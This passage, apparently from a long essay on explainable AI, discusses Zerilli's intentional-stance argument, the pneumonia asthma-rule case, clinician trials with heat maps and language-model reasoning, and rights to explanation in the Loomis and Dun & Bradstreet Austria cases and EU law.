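We can't tell the last reason from the first two by whether Ana accepts them, but we can by checking their predictions. The car is harder to rule out. Zerilli says we can use predictions to verify that the cited factors were at work, but the car passes this test for current applicants. He discusses an explanation that cites race when the model uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. He considers it somewhat misleading but still valuable, as long as it predicts the scores.

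The reverse case, as with Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading rules, is more worrying because a reviewer may wrongly conclude that a decision based on race was justified. Zerilli's condition should therefore cover inputs that have one factor but not the other, such as an applicant who owns a car but has no job. Anyone who can run the model can test such inputs.

Zerilli asks that the predictions be at least as accurate as those based on the reasons people give for their own decisions, but he admits that it may be impossible to measure how accurate those are. He also argues that machine-learning systems can't have ulterior motives, so people may assume that the systems act on the beliefs attributed to them. That assumption is reasonable for a program that only calculates a risk score, but less safe for the reasons a language model writes.

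The condition also excludes some explanations that Zerilli and colleagues had recommended earlier. One of their car insurance examples listed the share of drivers in various groups who had qualified for the lowest price, including 31% of those in the customer's age group. A customer can't predict much from that. Another example was the counterfactual that the customer would have qualified for the lowest price if they had driven at night 10% of the time or less. The customer can use this to predict other cases only if they know what else must stay the same.

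Zerilli asks for deeper explanations in several situations. The most obvious is when no short explanation predicts well, which can happen if many features matter about equally. A list of only a few features then predicts poorly, and a full list is no longer short. He also suggests expecting more from simple systems, since deep explanations of them are readily available. Another situation is when a reason is clear but nobody can judge it, because the model relies on a correlation that current knowledge doesn't explain. Engineers also need to know how a system works to repair or improve it.

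### Faulty designs and unreadable features

Günther and Kasirzadeh describe two kinds of situation in which they think algorithms should meet a higher standard than people. One is when a system's design is faulty. In 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed, killing 189 people. A sensor had sent a false reading of the aircraft's angle, and an automatic system that relied heavily on that one sensor pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This explanation is accurate, but it omits the design choice that allowed a single faulty sensor to cause a disaster.

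Zerilli's later paper accounts for this case, because he accepts that malfunctions call for an explanation of the design. Günther and Kasirzadeh point out that human behavior sometimes calls for a similar explanation. If someone with a neurological disorder swears involuntarily, the disorder explains this better than any belief or desire does. But engineers can usually examine and change a program in a way that nobody can with a brain. Because people choose how a program works, they also bear more responsibility for what it does.

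The other situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call proper black boxes. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures using 1,200 inputs, which represent the colours of pixels. One of its internal features might be

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

The network's output could be decided by something that doesn't correspond to anything a person would call a belief about dogs. Perhaps the network would have found a dog in one particular picture if the second pixel had been blue, but knowing this may not help anyone predict its answer for the next picture. A separate method could give an approximation in ordinary words, but Günther and Kasirzadeh doubt that anyone could verify it.

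They conclude that people have to explain such a network at the level of its design. It is unclear how much this would help, because the formula above is already part of a design explanation and nobody understands it. Their doubt about verification also seems too strong, since researchers can test an explanation by changing the input or the network's internal activity, as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California. Zerilli could add that a belief need not correspond to anything inside the network, as long as attributing it leads to good predictions.

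However, he and his critics agree that the intentional stance is not enough where no short explanation predicts well. If the design is unreadable too, anyone who demands a deeper explanation is in practice demanding better methods or a different model. Whether to use the network in the meantime depends on how well it performs in tests and how much harm its mistakes could do.

### Decisions for which the argument holds

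The argument as Hill states it fails. People are sometimes more transparent than machines, and even where they aren't, a machine may be more dangerous or much easier to inspect. Zerilli's later claim holds if the explanation must also predict the model's output in cases where factors that usually occur together do not. Someone with access to the model must check this, because neither Ana's satisfaction with a reason nor an officer's confidence in one is evidence that the reason predicts those cases correctly.

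On these terms, a short and incomplete reason can be enough for many routine decisions about individuals, such as refusing a loan or setting the price of car insurance. This applies when the model is narrow, its features mean something to people, and the question is whether a particular decision was justified. The argument gives much less support to short reasons from a general-purpose language model, whose mistakes are harder to anticipate. It gives no support to relying on short reasons when an engineer has to find a fault or a regulator has to decide whether a new kind of system is safe to use.

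Zerilli's claim also applies only to judging decisions. "You have no savings" may be enough for a regulator who wants to know whether refusing Ana was reasonable, but not for Ana if she wants to know how changing jobs would affect her chances.

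## Explanations of medical predictions

A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know whether to act on the model's prediction for that patient, and she may have to defend her choice to a colleague. The patient, who has the final say on treatment, may need a simpler explanation that doesn't assume clinical knowledge, according to *The IHI Rochester Report 2022 on Healthcare Informatics Research*. A regulator has to decide whether hospitals should use the model, which depends on how it performs across thousands of patients.

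The doctor seems the best placed of the three to rely on her own acceptance of an explanation, because she can compare it with what she knows about the disease. But a model can make dangerous errors that look reasonable when she considers each patient separately.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an 86% chance of assigning a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, compared with 77% for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the researchers still judged the networks too risky to use, because another program had learned from pneumonia records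 the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

The rule matched the records, in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients. They did so because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher, so a hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment.

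The researchers knew several ways to correct a neural network that treated asthma as lowering the risk of death, but they worried about what else it might have learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody could have found this by inspecting the network. So the researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but could be corrected by changing its weight for asthma.

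Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a more accurate kind of readable model, which adds up separate contributions:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. The model had 46 features and used ten pairs, so a doctor could look through the whole model as 56 graphs. It ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression did, and about as well as the neural networks had.

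One graph showed asthma lowering the risk of death. A doctor can delete or redraw such a graph. Suppose asthma contributes −0.3 and a patient's total is −2.2, which means a 10% risk. Deleting the graph raises the total to −1.9 and the risk to 13%. If doctors instead redraw it so that asthma contributes +0.3, the total becomes −1.6 and the risk 17%.

In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get earlier or more intensive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned the pattern for chest pain as well, but nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it. The graph for heart rate revealed a quirk in the records, which listed a rate of 0 for 91% of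 patients, apparently because staff had entered 0 whenever the rate was normal or they hadn't measured it.

### Reasonable explanations of single patients

Explanations of single predictions could easily have missed the asthma problem. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with almost 4,000 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. To explain a prediction, they listed the six terms that raised that patient's predicted risk the most. One patient had stayed in hospital 19 times in the past year and had taken large doses of an antibiotic, so a high predicted risk was easy to believe.

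For a pneumonia patient with asthma, a list of this kind would not have mentioned asthma, because the model counted it as lowering the risk. The doctor might have agreed that the listed fast breathing and fever were bad signs but still sent the patient home because the total risk was low, and the patient would probably have been happy with that decision.

A list that also included the factors lowering the risk would have given the doctor a chance to notice the mistake. Unless asthma is part of a pair, the model subtracts the same amount for everyone who has it, so one complete explanation is enough to reveal the error. But she might have dismissed her doubts, because people with asthma may notice trouble with their breathing early and seek help sooner. That would make a lower risk plausible, and it may even be part of the reason fewer of them died. The explanation would then be faithful to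 the model, plausible, and partly right about the world, but sending the patient home would still be dangerous.

Reading the whole model doesn't replace medical knowledge. The graph shows that asthma lowers the prediction, but a doctor has to know about intensive care to see why. The graph for age has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first. The second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be due to chance.

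### London's case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from the asthma case. He argues that the model is right about asthma if the aim is to predict who will die given the usual care, and that the mistake is to use that prediction to decide who needs the care. He wants developers to work out which question their data can answer, test the model on that question, and restrict it to that use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, partly agrees, saying the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but not for choosing treatment.

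London's wider argument starts with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineering theories describe the relevant causes almost completely. Medicine often has no such theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to prescribe both because they could see that patients benefited.

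Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that doctors should prefer a black box if careful tests show it is more accurate than the alternatives, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Being able to read a model can even lead doctors to misuse it, if they mistake its associations for causes they can act on.

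The history of mastectomy also shows why human acceptance isn't enough, since surgeons were long convinced by a theory that turned out to be wrong. London's conclusion matters less where a readable model is just as accurate, as one was for pneumonia.

It also depends on having the right test. A test on held-back records would not have revealed the asthma problem, because the patients in those records had received the same intensive care. Caruana points out that such a test gives the model a better score for predicting that these patients will survive. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice would have revealed the problem, but only by sending people with asthma home. London wants trials before hospitals adopt a system, and a careful trial could stop early, but the graphs revealed the danger without putting anyone at risk.

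London could reply that anyone who asked how doctors had treated the patients in the records would have foreseen the danger without reading a model. That may be true for asthma, but the researchers of the 1990s knew about this kind of problem and still missed it with chest pain.

### What a highlighted region means

In 2021, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues raised a different objection, arguing that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. One common method for medical images is the heat map, a saliency map that highlights regions in colour. Ghassemi and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" that "relies on humans to decide what a given explanation might mean", in a passage that Günther and colleagues quote.

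Suppose a heat map highlights the lower part of the left lung. The model may have responded to fluid, to the edge of the heart, or to a texture from the X-ray machine. The map shows only which region influenced the prediction, so a doctor who already suspects pneumonia will naturally supply the reason herself and assume it was the fluid.

Heat maps may also highlight the wrong place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that they were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. The maps may have misrepresented the models, or they may have correctly shown that the models were relying on something other than the disease, and a doctor can't tell which from a single map.

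Ghassemi still thinks people should use explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of her talks. Unlike a doctor at the bedside, an auditor can compare thousands of explanations. One heat map that highlights the corner of an X-ray may mean nothing, but if most heat maps highlight that corner, the model is probably using a label that the hospital printed there.

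### Replies in defence of explanations

Defenders answer that an explanation can help a doctor without reproducing the model's reasoning. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve people's functional understanding of a system, increase the accuracy of doctors who work with it, and help those doctors justify their decisions.

Functional understanding means knowing what a system tends to do, even without knowing how it does it. An explanation provides this only if it holds for more than one patient, which a doctor can't assume without something like the SHAP card. The point about justification is a better answer to Ghassemi. If a heat map draws a doctor's attention to a shadow she had overlooked, she can examine the shadow and cite it as her reason, regardless of what the model responded to there. But if the highlighted area looks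 normal to her, she again has to guess what the model responded to.

Other kinds of explanation may leave physicians less to guess. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests contrastive explanations, which show the factors that led to one prediction rather than another. A physician could then compare those factors with her own reasoning and decide whether she agrees.

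In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to those who would rely on testing. They argue that explanations protect against losing control of AI systems, and that clinical testing alone can't prevent this loss. Their argument has some merit, because testing shows how often a model is wrong but doesn't tell a doctor whether it is wrong about a particular patient. In a review of the debate, Blackman finds the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not for all medical AI that lacks explanations. The case for explanations therefore depends largely on whether they help the doctors who supervise a model catch its mistakes.

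### Trials with image explanations

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without help and were right 73.0% of the time.

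The clinicians then assessed six more patients with a model's ratings. The model was reasonably accurate for three patients. For the other three, the researchers had deliberately biased it, for example so that it rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
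| Standard model, rating only | +2.9 |
| Standard model, rating and heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, rating only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, rating and heat map | −9.1 |

For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This is about as clear a warning as a heat map can give, yet the maps recovered only about two of the lost points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The statistical range runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the maps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have made up for the harm the biased model did.

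Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating, which is close to Ghassemi's objection. The trial doesn't show whether a different explanation would have worked. Telling clinicians in one sentence how the whole model behaves, that it rates pneumonia as likely in everyone aged 80 or over, might have helped far more than a heat map for each patient.

Explanations can also affect confidence and accuracy differently. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports an earlier trial by Susanne Gaube and colleagues. Physicians who were not radiologists read chest X-rays significantly better when the advice came with marks on the image. Radiologists became more confident but not significantly more accurate.

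Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues separated these effects more carefully in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025). Nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first unaided, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations too. The explanations compared parts of each scan with parts of scans from the model's training data, much as a sonographer might compare a fetus to one she saw at 30 weeks.

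| | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Share of estimates that agreed with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

Seeing the model's predictions greatly reduced participants' error. Adding explanations made no significant difference to error, agreement or trust, but slightly raised participants' confidence. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it.

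Participants differed widely in ways the averages don't show. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after seeing explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Those who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, though Nicolson and colleagues note that earlier research by Nagendran and colleagues on prescribing found no such link. The trial had ten participants doing a task they hadn't trained for, so neither this link nor the lack of an average effect is very secure.

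### Trials with written reasoning

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which require less guesswork to interpret than heat maps. But access to a language model doesn't necessarily help physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial published in 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model as well as their ordinary resources had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their ordinary resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

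In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of the advice affects accuracy. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

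| Advice | Accuracy of the model's first choice | Radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

As in the chess experiment, people's ratings did not reflect how much each form helped them. Radiologists rated the three forms as about equally helpful, although only the reasoning significantly improved their diagnoses.

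Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their view that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses far less often than those who saw five possible diagnoses, but just as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. Those who saw the reasoning don't seem to have checked it very closely, because they followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was wrong and 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was right.

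Part of the gain may also have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. But when Spitzer and colleagues analyzed only the cases where the model was either right in all three forms or wrong in all three, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this also removed the cases where advice could make the most difference. The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, which fits London's view that accuracy deserves more attention than explanation.

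Another trial shows more directly how persuasive reasoning can backfire. Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul had ten readers assess 100 chest images with help from language models, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026). GPT-5 was right 76% of the time working from radiologists' written descriptions, compared with 27% for GPT-4o working from the images.

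When the model's written reasons were of high quality, readers' odds of rejecting a correct suggestion fell by 21%, but their odds of accepting a wrong one rose by 71%. For a woman with a lump on her chest wall, the model wrongly suggested a synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, and described the scan so convincingly that four of five readers agreed. More expert readers were considerably less likely to accept wrong suggestions. This weakens the hope that explanations will make up for a lack of expertise, because the people who most need an explanation are the least able to tell when it is wrong.

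### What regulators ask for

Regulators have partly adopted the idea that explanations protect patients. Malcom and Smith note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review it. A 2016 US law goes further by exempting some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption, which looks wise given Jabbour's results.

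In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. For the model as a whole, the regulators ask manufacturers to communicate its medical purpose, intended patients, performance, and known limitations and biases. They ask for the logic behind an output only when it is available. These priorities are sensible if London is right, and they allow accurate models that nobody can explain.

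Günther and colleagues cite Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which in certain circumstances entitles people affected by a decision, including patients, to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to a list of high-risk uses, including emergency triage, but not to every medical device.

In the asthma case, a regulator could have missed the problem by relying on a disclosure of performance and known biases, because nobody knew about the bias until someone read a model. Accuracy figures for each patient group often reveal unfair treatment, but here they would have been reassuring because the model correctly predicted that most patients with asthma would survive. To find the problem, the regulator would also have had to ask what care the patients in the training records received, and whether hospitals that used the model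 would stop giving it.

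## Explanations in courts and legal challenges

A regulator judges a model by how it treats thousands of people, while a court usually hears one person who wants one decision changed. If the lender tells Ana to save some money and apply again, it offers her recourse, which accepts the refusal. If she thinks the refusal was a mistake, she needs contestability, the ability to show that the decision was wrong and get it reversed. Recourse and contestability can require quite different information.

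### A secret score at sentencing

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the defendant challenged a sentence that drew on COMPAS, the secret risk score that Rudin later criticised. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with three COMPAS scores on a scale from one to ten, all of which rated Loomis at high risk of reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, and risk tools that suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to eleven years in total, six of them in confinement.

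Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and that he could not check whether the scores were accurate. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the tool's workings as a trade secret and would not reveal how it weighed the answers or calculated the scores. Loomis did receive his scores and a list of 21 questions with his recorded answers, such as 12 previous arrests. According to a guide published by the company, the scores depended largely on criminal history.

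The justices held that this was enough. Loomis could point out any wrong answers and argue that other facts showed the scores to be mistaken. He had also seen the same report as the judge, whereas judges in earlier cases had relied on information they withheld from the defendants. The scores had not decided the sentence, either. The trial judge said afterwards that it would have been "exactly the same" without them.

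Being able to check the answers helps, but less than it seems to. Suppose the lender showed Ana her three recorded answers but kept its formula secret. Correcting a record that wrongly said she had debt would raise her score but not get her the loan, while correcting one that wrongly left out her savings would get her the loan. She couldn't tell which mistake was worth contesting. Loomis had the same problem with 21 answers, and he couldn't have noticed a mistake in the weights or the calculation.

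The secrecy also affected the court. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the State said it only compared each offender with others of the same gender. Nobody in court could settle the question, yet the justices concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. They had also refused Northpointe's request to file a brief about it, although Abrahamson wrote that the court needed all the help it could get.

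The argument that the scores made no difference is stronger, because secrecy about them would do no harm if they didn't affect the sentence. But the only evidence for it was the judge's own account, and he had cited the risk tools in his decision. People can be sincere and still wrong about what influenced them, as the experiment with the switched photographs showed. If a program had passed the sentence, someone could have deleted the scores and run it again to see whether the sentence changed.

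The justices restricted how judges may use COMPAS. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Judges must also give reasons that support the sentence without the scores. Every report with COMPAS scores must include warnings that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that the tool was not designed for sentencing. It must also include warnings that some studies suggest the scores overrate the risk from minority offenders and that nobody had yet validated them for Wisconsin.

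These warnings are a kind of global explanation, and some are useful. The court gives the example of a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failing supervision, who will get a medium or high score for violence despite never having committed a violent offence. A judge who knows this can interpret the score more sensibly. But most of the warnings give a judge a reason to doubt the score without indicating how far to adjust it, or in which direction.

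### An automated refusal in Austria

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in February 2025 in a case about a phone contract.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes how a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough, though *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. The agency told her only that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not a sufficient explanation.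 Similarly, the lender could truthfully tell Ana that a job and savings count equally, and she would still not know that she needs both.

The parties then disagreed about what the agency had to disclose. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose the data about CK that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

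The CJEU instead requires an explanation that enables the person to understand the automated decision and challenge it, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the agency must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied so that people can tell which of their data it used. Sending a complicated formula or a detailed list of every step does not meet this duty, because most people could not follow either. The law firm Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* quotes the court as asking for "simple ways" to convey the reasons for a decision or the criteria behind it.

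The judges also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. It works well for Ana, but it works for Ben only if the lender considers several changes together, because he needs both a job and savings.

The Vienna court had wanted the formula because it believed that without the items on the expert's list, nobody could verify whether the agency's information was consistent and accurate. This standard doesn't fully address that concern, because a plain sentence is easier to understand than a formula but harder to check. If the agency had told CK that a different address would have made her creditworthy, she could not have checked whether that was true.

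The CJEU's approach to trade secrets partly solves this problem. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. An independent official can therefore compare the explanation with the formula, even if CK never sees it, whereas in Wisconsin neither the defendant nor the judges could do so. The requirement to weigh each case also rules out a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a business secret.

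### Rights to an explanation in December 2026

Three EU laws now contain a right to an explanation that could matter to someone like Ana.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects rests solely on automated processing | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and expected consequences |
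| AI Act, Article 86 | Someone makes such a decision using the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |

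In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU largely stopped lenders from avoiding the "solely" condition in the first row by having a clerk approve whatever the program recommends. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, calculating a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. A European lender that wanted to copy the argument from Wisconsin would have to show that the score played only a small part in its decision.

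The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a person uses a high-risk system's output, so it could cover cases that the GDPR does not. But *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right elsewhere. It concludes that the relevant rule for credit scoring is in the Consumer Credit Directive. EU countries had to apply that directive from 20 November 2026, so the right is only a few weeks old.

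How the AI Act applies is less clear. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so companies may dispute whether anyone can use it before those dates. Ana would lose little from the delay, because the GDPR and the credit rules already cover her.

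### Four levels of contestability

A right to an explanation is useful for a challenge only if the explanation can show that the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, by Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König, examines what "wrong" could mean. They distinguish three decisions about the same applicant:

- The ideal decision is to approve the applicant if they will in fact repay.
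- The warranted decision is to approve the applicant if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability that someone with the features x repays, and τ is the lender's threshold.
- The actual decision is to approve the applicant if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ stands for the features on record, which may contain errors.

Suppose Ana's score of 0.4 is an accurate probability that she will repay. Refusing her is then warranted, because the lender has decided not to lend at those odds. But four in ten applicants like her would have repaid, and for them the refusal was not ideal. An applicant can therefore contest a decision at two levels, as unwarranted or as not ideal. Two weaker levels concern the model's behaviour on similar inputs.

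| Level | What has gone wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true features warranted approval | Errors in the data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes an unwarranted decision about the applicant or someone similar | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
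| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for the applicant or someone similar, perhaps without affecting any decision | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

People usually defend explanations as a basis for challenges by arguing that they can be compared with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this comparison can reveal errors, but prove that it reaches only the two lowest levels. For example, their model refused a German credit applicant but would have accepted the same person for a slightly larger loan. Such similar applications surely deserve the same answer, so the model must be wrong about one of them. But the error may be in accepting the larger loan, in which case the refusal was right.

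In a small example adapted slightly from theirs, each applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repayment, and the approval threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. The counterfactual is that at 0.26 the estimate would have been 0.52 and the lender would have approved the loan. The model's mistake is about the applicant at 0.26, who has only a 26% chance of repaying. The applicant at 0.2 has found an error but has no case, because a 20% chance of repaying is also below the threshold.

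LIME can reveal even less. For an approved applicant at 0.6, it correctly shows that the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability rises. The estimates are wrong, but everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 still gets the right decision. Anchors have the same limitation as counterfactuals. If an anchor conflicts with what people regard as a good reason for the opposite decision, the model must be wrong about some cases that fit both, but the applicant's case may not be one of them.

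The rules of thumb can also be wrong. A lender has good reason to treat otherwise similar applicants of 17 and 18 differently, because only the 18-year-old can sign a contract. More income usually makes repayment more likely, but a very high income may come from unstable self-employment. An explanation that offends common sense is therefore a good reason to examine the model more closely, but weak grounds for reversing a particular decision, since most models make some mistakes.

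### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose better evidence, beginning with disagreement among models. Developers make many choices that the data do not settle, such as the random numbers with which training begins, and different choices produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, of which 65 refuse Ana and 35 approve her. If she deserves approval, 65 of them are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 35 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her. In general,

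chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This is useful because people can calculate it without knowing the right answer. However, the smaller share can never exceed one half, so the formula alone cannot show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right. It also ignores whether the lender's own model is in the majority. If 90 of the models approved Ana and the lender used one of the ten that refused her, the formula would give only 10%, although her case would look much better than before. Disagreement seems a good reason to have a person reconsider the decision, but not to reverse it automatically.

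Errors in the data are a more straightforward ground for a challenge. A lender's records may be out of date or include a court judgment against someone else with the same name. If Ana does have savings and the lender's records show none, correcting the entry gets her the loan. The lender can hardly object without questioning the model it relies on. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see their data and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. Loomis could check his answers but had no such way to find out what difference a correction would make.

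People can also present facts that the model never considered. If a program flags a student's work as cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that beliefs should take account of all available evidence. They support it with a theorem that optimal predictions from more features lead, on average, to no more mistaken decisions than those from fewer features. As stated, the theorem holds for a decision threshold of 0.5. With a stricter threshold, extra information can increase the number of mistakes, so the theorem holds only if some mistakes count as more serious than others.

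New facts are hard to use in practice because the lender has no model of what they mean. If Ana says her employer has just guaranteed her job for five years, somebody has to judge how much this improves her chances of repaying. The burden of making that argument shifts to her, and a clerk has to be willing to listen. But new facts are the only kind of evidence that can help someone whose prediction was exactly what the model's data warranted.

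Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all of this. It gives them the right to express their point of view and contest certain automated decisions, and its preamble says companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. The CJEU's remark about changes in the data fits their proposal for alternative inputs. A right to know how 99 other models would have decided requires a much bolder reading of the law, and lenders would object to the cost of training those models. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a company can't give people what they need to contest a decision, perhaps it should not automate that decision.

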